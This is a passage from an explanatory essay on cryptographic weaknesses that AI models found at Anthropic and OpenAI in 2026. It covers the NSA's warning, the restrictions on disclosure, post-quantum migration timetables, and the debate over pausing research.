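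Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two earlier attacks that its researchers found in July using Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and the other worked against a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected a working product, and nobody has a quantum computer that could run the attack on HAWK. The withheld findings, by contrast, concern cryptography that people already depend on.

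### Restrictions on the findings and on research

The companies restricted access to their findings and consulted the government on what to disclose and when. Anthropic and OpenAI also tightened security around their most capable models. They were adding safeguards to stop their models, including those used only by their own staff, from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Anthropic was therefore blocking Claude from the kind of work that had produced the findings.

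These safeguards may also hinder honest researchers, depending on what the companies count as "widely used". An academic testing an experimental scheme might still get help from Claude, while one looking for weaknesses in ML-KEM might not, especially as more products adopt it. The safeguards also don't stop anyone from using open-weight models instead.

*NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that the NSA had asked both companies to stop cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also reported a request to pause, but said it was unclear whether every company had complied. On 8 December, the NSA pushed back against such reports, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). The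 joint statement announced no pause and argued against slowing legitimate research.

### Months for rivals, years for migration

Moving to new encryption takes much longer than rivals have recently taken to match withheld models. The table measures time from the NSA's warning on 2 December 2026.

| Who | What is due | Date | Months after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Their own systems, critical ones sooner | First half of 2027 | up to 7 |
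| Google | Its own switch | 2029 | 25 to 37 |
| US federal agencies | New key establishment | 2030 | 37 to 49 |
| UK organisations with valuable data or critical systems | Highest-priority actions | 1 January 2031 | 49 |
| US federal agencies | New signatures | 2031 | 49 to 61 |
| Users of NIST standards | End of the old public-key algorithms | After 2035 | 109 |

The federal dates are from EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026). Otto gives a single deadline of 2030, which an executive order earlier in the year had brought forward from 2035. According to Ivezic (2026), in *NIST IR 8547 Final*, NIST will also deprecate the two main families of old public-key algorithms after 2030, which in NIST's usage means organisations may still use them but must accept some risk. From 1 January 2027, new purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant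 algorithms, but that rule doesn't replace existing equipment.

All the US dates were set before the warning. Britain's did not change either, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC Post-Quantum Cryptography Advice* (2026), although the NCSC now called for urgent action. The two companies that made the findings have brought their own migration forward by years. This suggests they consider the official timetables too slow, at least for obvious espionage targets like themselves.

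It took about seven months for a downloadable model to match Mythos. If an open-weight developer matched the models behind the cryptographic findings about seven months after the warning, anyone could download such a model in July 2027, just after Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish their migration. Britain's target date for the most urgent migration work would still be three and a half years away.

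A mathematical discovery, however, may take more or less time to reproduce than a model. A comparable model might never find the same weakness, or might need expert guidance and a great deal of computing. Rediscovery could also be faster, since an outside mathematician needs only the right idea. The evidence so far favours a short interval. Anthropic and OpenAI made their discoveries separately within a few months, and VandeHei reports that Google, to a lesser extent, had also told the government of unexpectedly fast progress in the field. But all three are at the frontier, so their progress is weaker evidence of how soon a developer some months behind would succeed.

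Even a four-year delay, as long as the one GCHQ gained through secrecy in the 1970s, would barely be enough, because it would end in December 2030, a month before the British date.

### What the time can still protect

The delay can still protect a great deal of sensitive data if organisations convert their most important systems first. In an invented example, a bank needs five years to convert 1,000 systems at a steady pace, and 20 of them carry 70% of its most sensitive data. After seven months it has converted about 117. If it chose them at random, it has protected about 12% of that data on average. If it started with the important 20, it has protected at least 70%. NIST likewise wants organisations to convert high-risk and critical systems first, and *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (Coker, 2026) describes guidance for US agencies on how to do so.

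The NSA also told operators to list the algorithms they use, identify equipment they cannot update, and move to TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol that secures web connections. A few large companies can help many others at once because they run the browsers, phones and cloud services that handle much of the world's traffic. Apple, Amazon, Google, Cloudflare and Microsoft were among eight companies that urged organisations to switch "as soon as possible". Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote that his company had been briefed, so at least one large operator had more information than the public.

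Data that someone has already intercepted is harder to protect. According to the NSA, adversaries are collecting encrypted information now so that they can read it later. Changing the encryption afterwards doesn't help with those recordings. Let $M$ be the time until an organisation converts a system, $S$ the time its data must stay secret after being sent, and $L$ the time until an attacker can break the old encryption. Some recorded data will be exposed too early if

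$$M + S > L.$$

A shop that switches to new encryption in six months, and whose customers' card numbers expire within three years, is safe if the old encryption lasts three and a half years. A hospital that takes three years to switch and must keep records private for 50 needs the old encryption to last 53 years. A longer delay therefore has some lasting value here even if nobody uses it to prepare, because some secrets stop mattering in the meantime.

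By contrast, an attacker who can forge an old type of signature in 2032 gains little if everyone has stopped accepting it by then. This is a good reason for the US timetable to put key establishment a year earlier than signatures.

The lattice papers add another reason for care, because the replacement might also weaken one day. One precaution is to combine an old and a new method when establishing a key, so that an attacker has to break both. Another is *cryptographic agility*, which means building systems so that their owners can swap algorithms without rebuilding everything else. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) recommends it because cryptography is developing faster than usual. Agility is harder for operators of old infrastructure, who often lack the money and staff for even one replacement. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, wanted most users to take a "measured approach",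 which is sensible because hurried changes can introduce new flaws.

### Careful disclosure or slower research

Goldwasser supports keeping dangerous details secret while people assess them and prepare a remedy. She also welcomes closer coordination between AI companies, security agencies and cryptographers. But she opposes slowing the research itself, because cryptography became reliable through decades of open research and attempts to break it, and a pause by responsible researchers would not stop an adversary from making the same discovery. She expects AI to help design stronger systems as well as attack existing ones. The essay discloses her commercial interest as a co-founder of Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products.

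In July, Matthew Green, another cryptographer, made a related argument about timing. Willison (2026) quotes a passage in which Green wrote that there could hardly be a better time for AI to get good at breaking codes, because the world is choosing new ones. Finding a weakness in a candidate such as HAWK does little harm before anyone depends on it. But Green was writing about a public capability, and more about new methods than the old ones people still use.

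The main argument for restriction is the risk of theft. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China could steal the companies' work and build on it. Every additional researcher, document and model gives spies another target, and no government could take back a stolen proof. Further research might also turn a weakness with little practical use into an attack that takes few resources, years before most organisations have switched to new cryptography. Limiting the work to a small team would reduce both risks while still showing how urgent the migration is.

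The time gained by a pause depends on how close others are to making the same discoveries. If only a few US companies could make them before 2030, a pause might protect years of communications. If foreign laboratories are months behind, a pause would gain little time and leave defenders knowing less about what was coming. The separate discoveries at Anthropic and OpenAI make a gain of years hard to believe, although they don't show how close foreign laboratories are.

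Another drawback of leaving further work to a team that coordinates with the NSA is that the agency also breaks foreign codes and could have its own uses for an unpublished weakness. Independent cryptographers can't check the agency's judgement of the danger without seeing the findings, so the scrutiny that Goldwasser values is missing for now, even if the companies continue their research.

### A warning without details

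Defenders could start useful work after the warning because they already had a remedy they could install without seeing the attack. Keeping the method secret therefore hinders them less than it would with a software flaw, though they can rank their systems only by the value of the data, not by how exposed each one is.

Rivals could also learn from the same warning that a search could succeed. To use invented figures, suppose a search costs $10 million and success would be worth $200 million to a hostile government. At a 2% chance of success, the expected return is $4 million, so the search is a poor investment. If the warning raises the government's estimate to 20%, the expected return is $40 million. A government that was already searching would learn less from the warning. Anyone following the subject had seen Anthropic's results in July and could read Pimpale's essay in September.

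Each later clarification from officials and the companies also narrowed the search. Within a day of the NSA's warning, outsiders were publishing guesses about the affected algorithms. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, describes an "information vacuum" in which speculation grew increasingly dire, including fears that banks were days or weeks from danger. The companies issued their joint statement partly to calm this speculation, but it revealed a little more.

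VandeHei writes that the companies and the administration had discussed the matter privately since the summer. Rivals got no official hint during those months, but hospitals and power companies also had no new reason to speed up their preparations. The NSA went public sooner than even the companies had expected.
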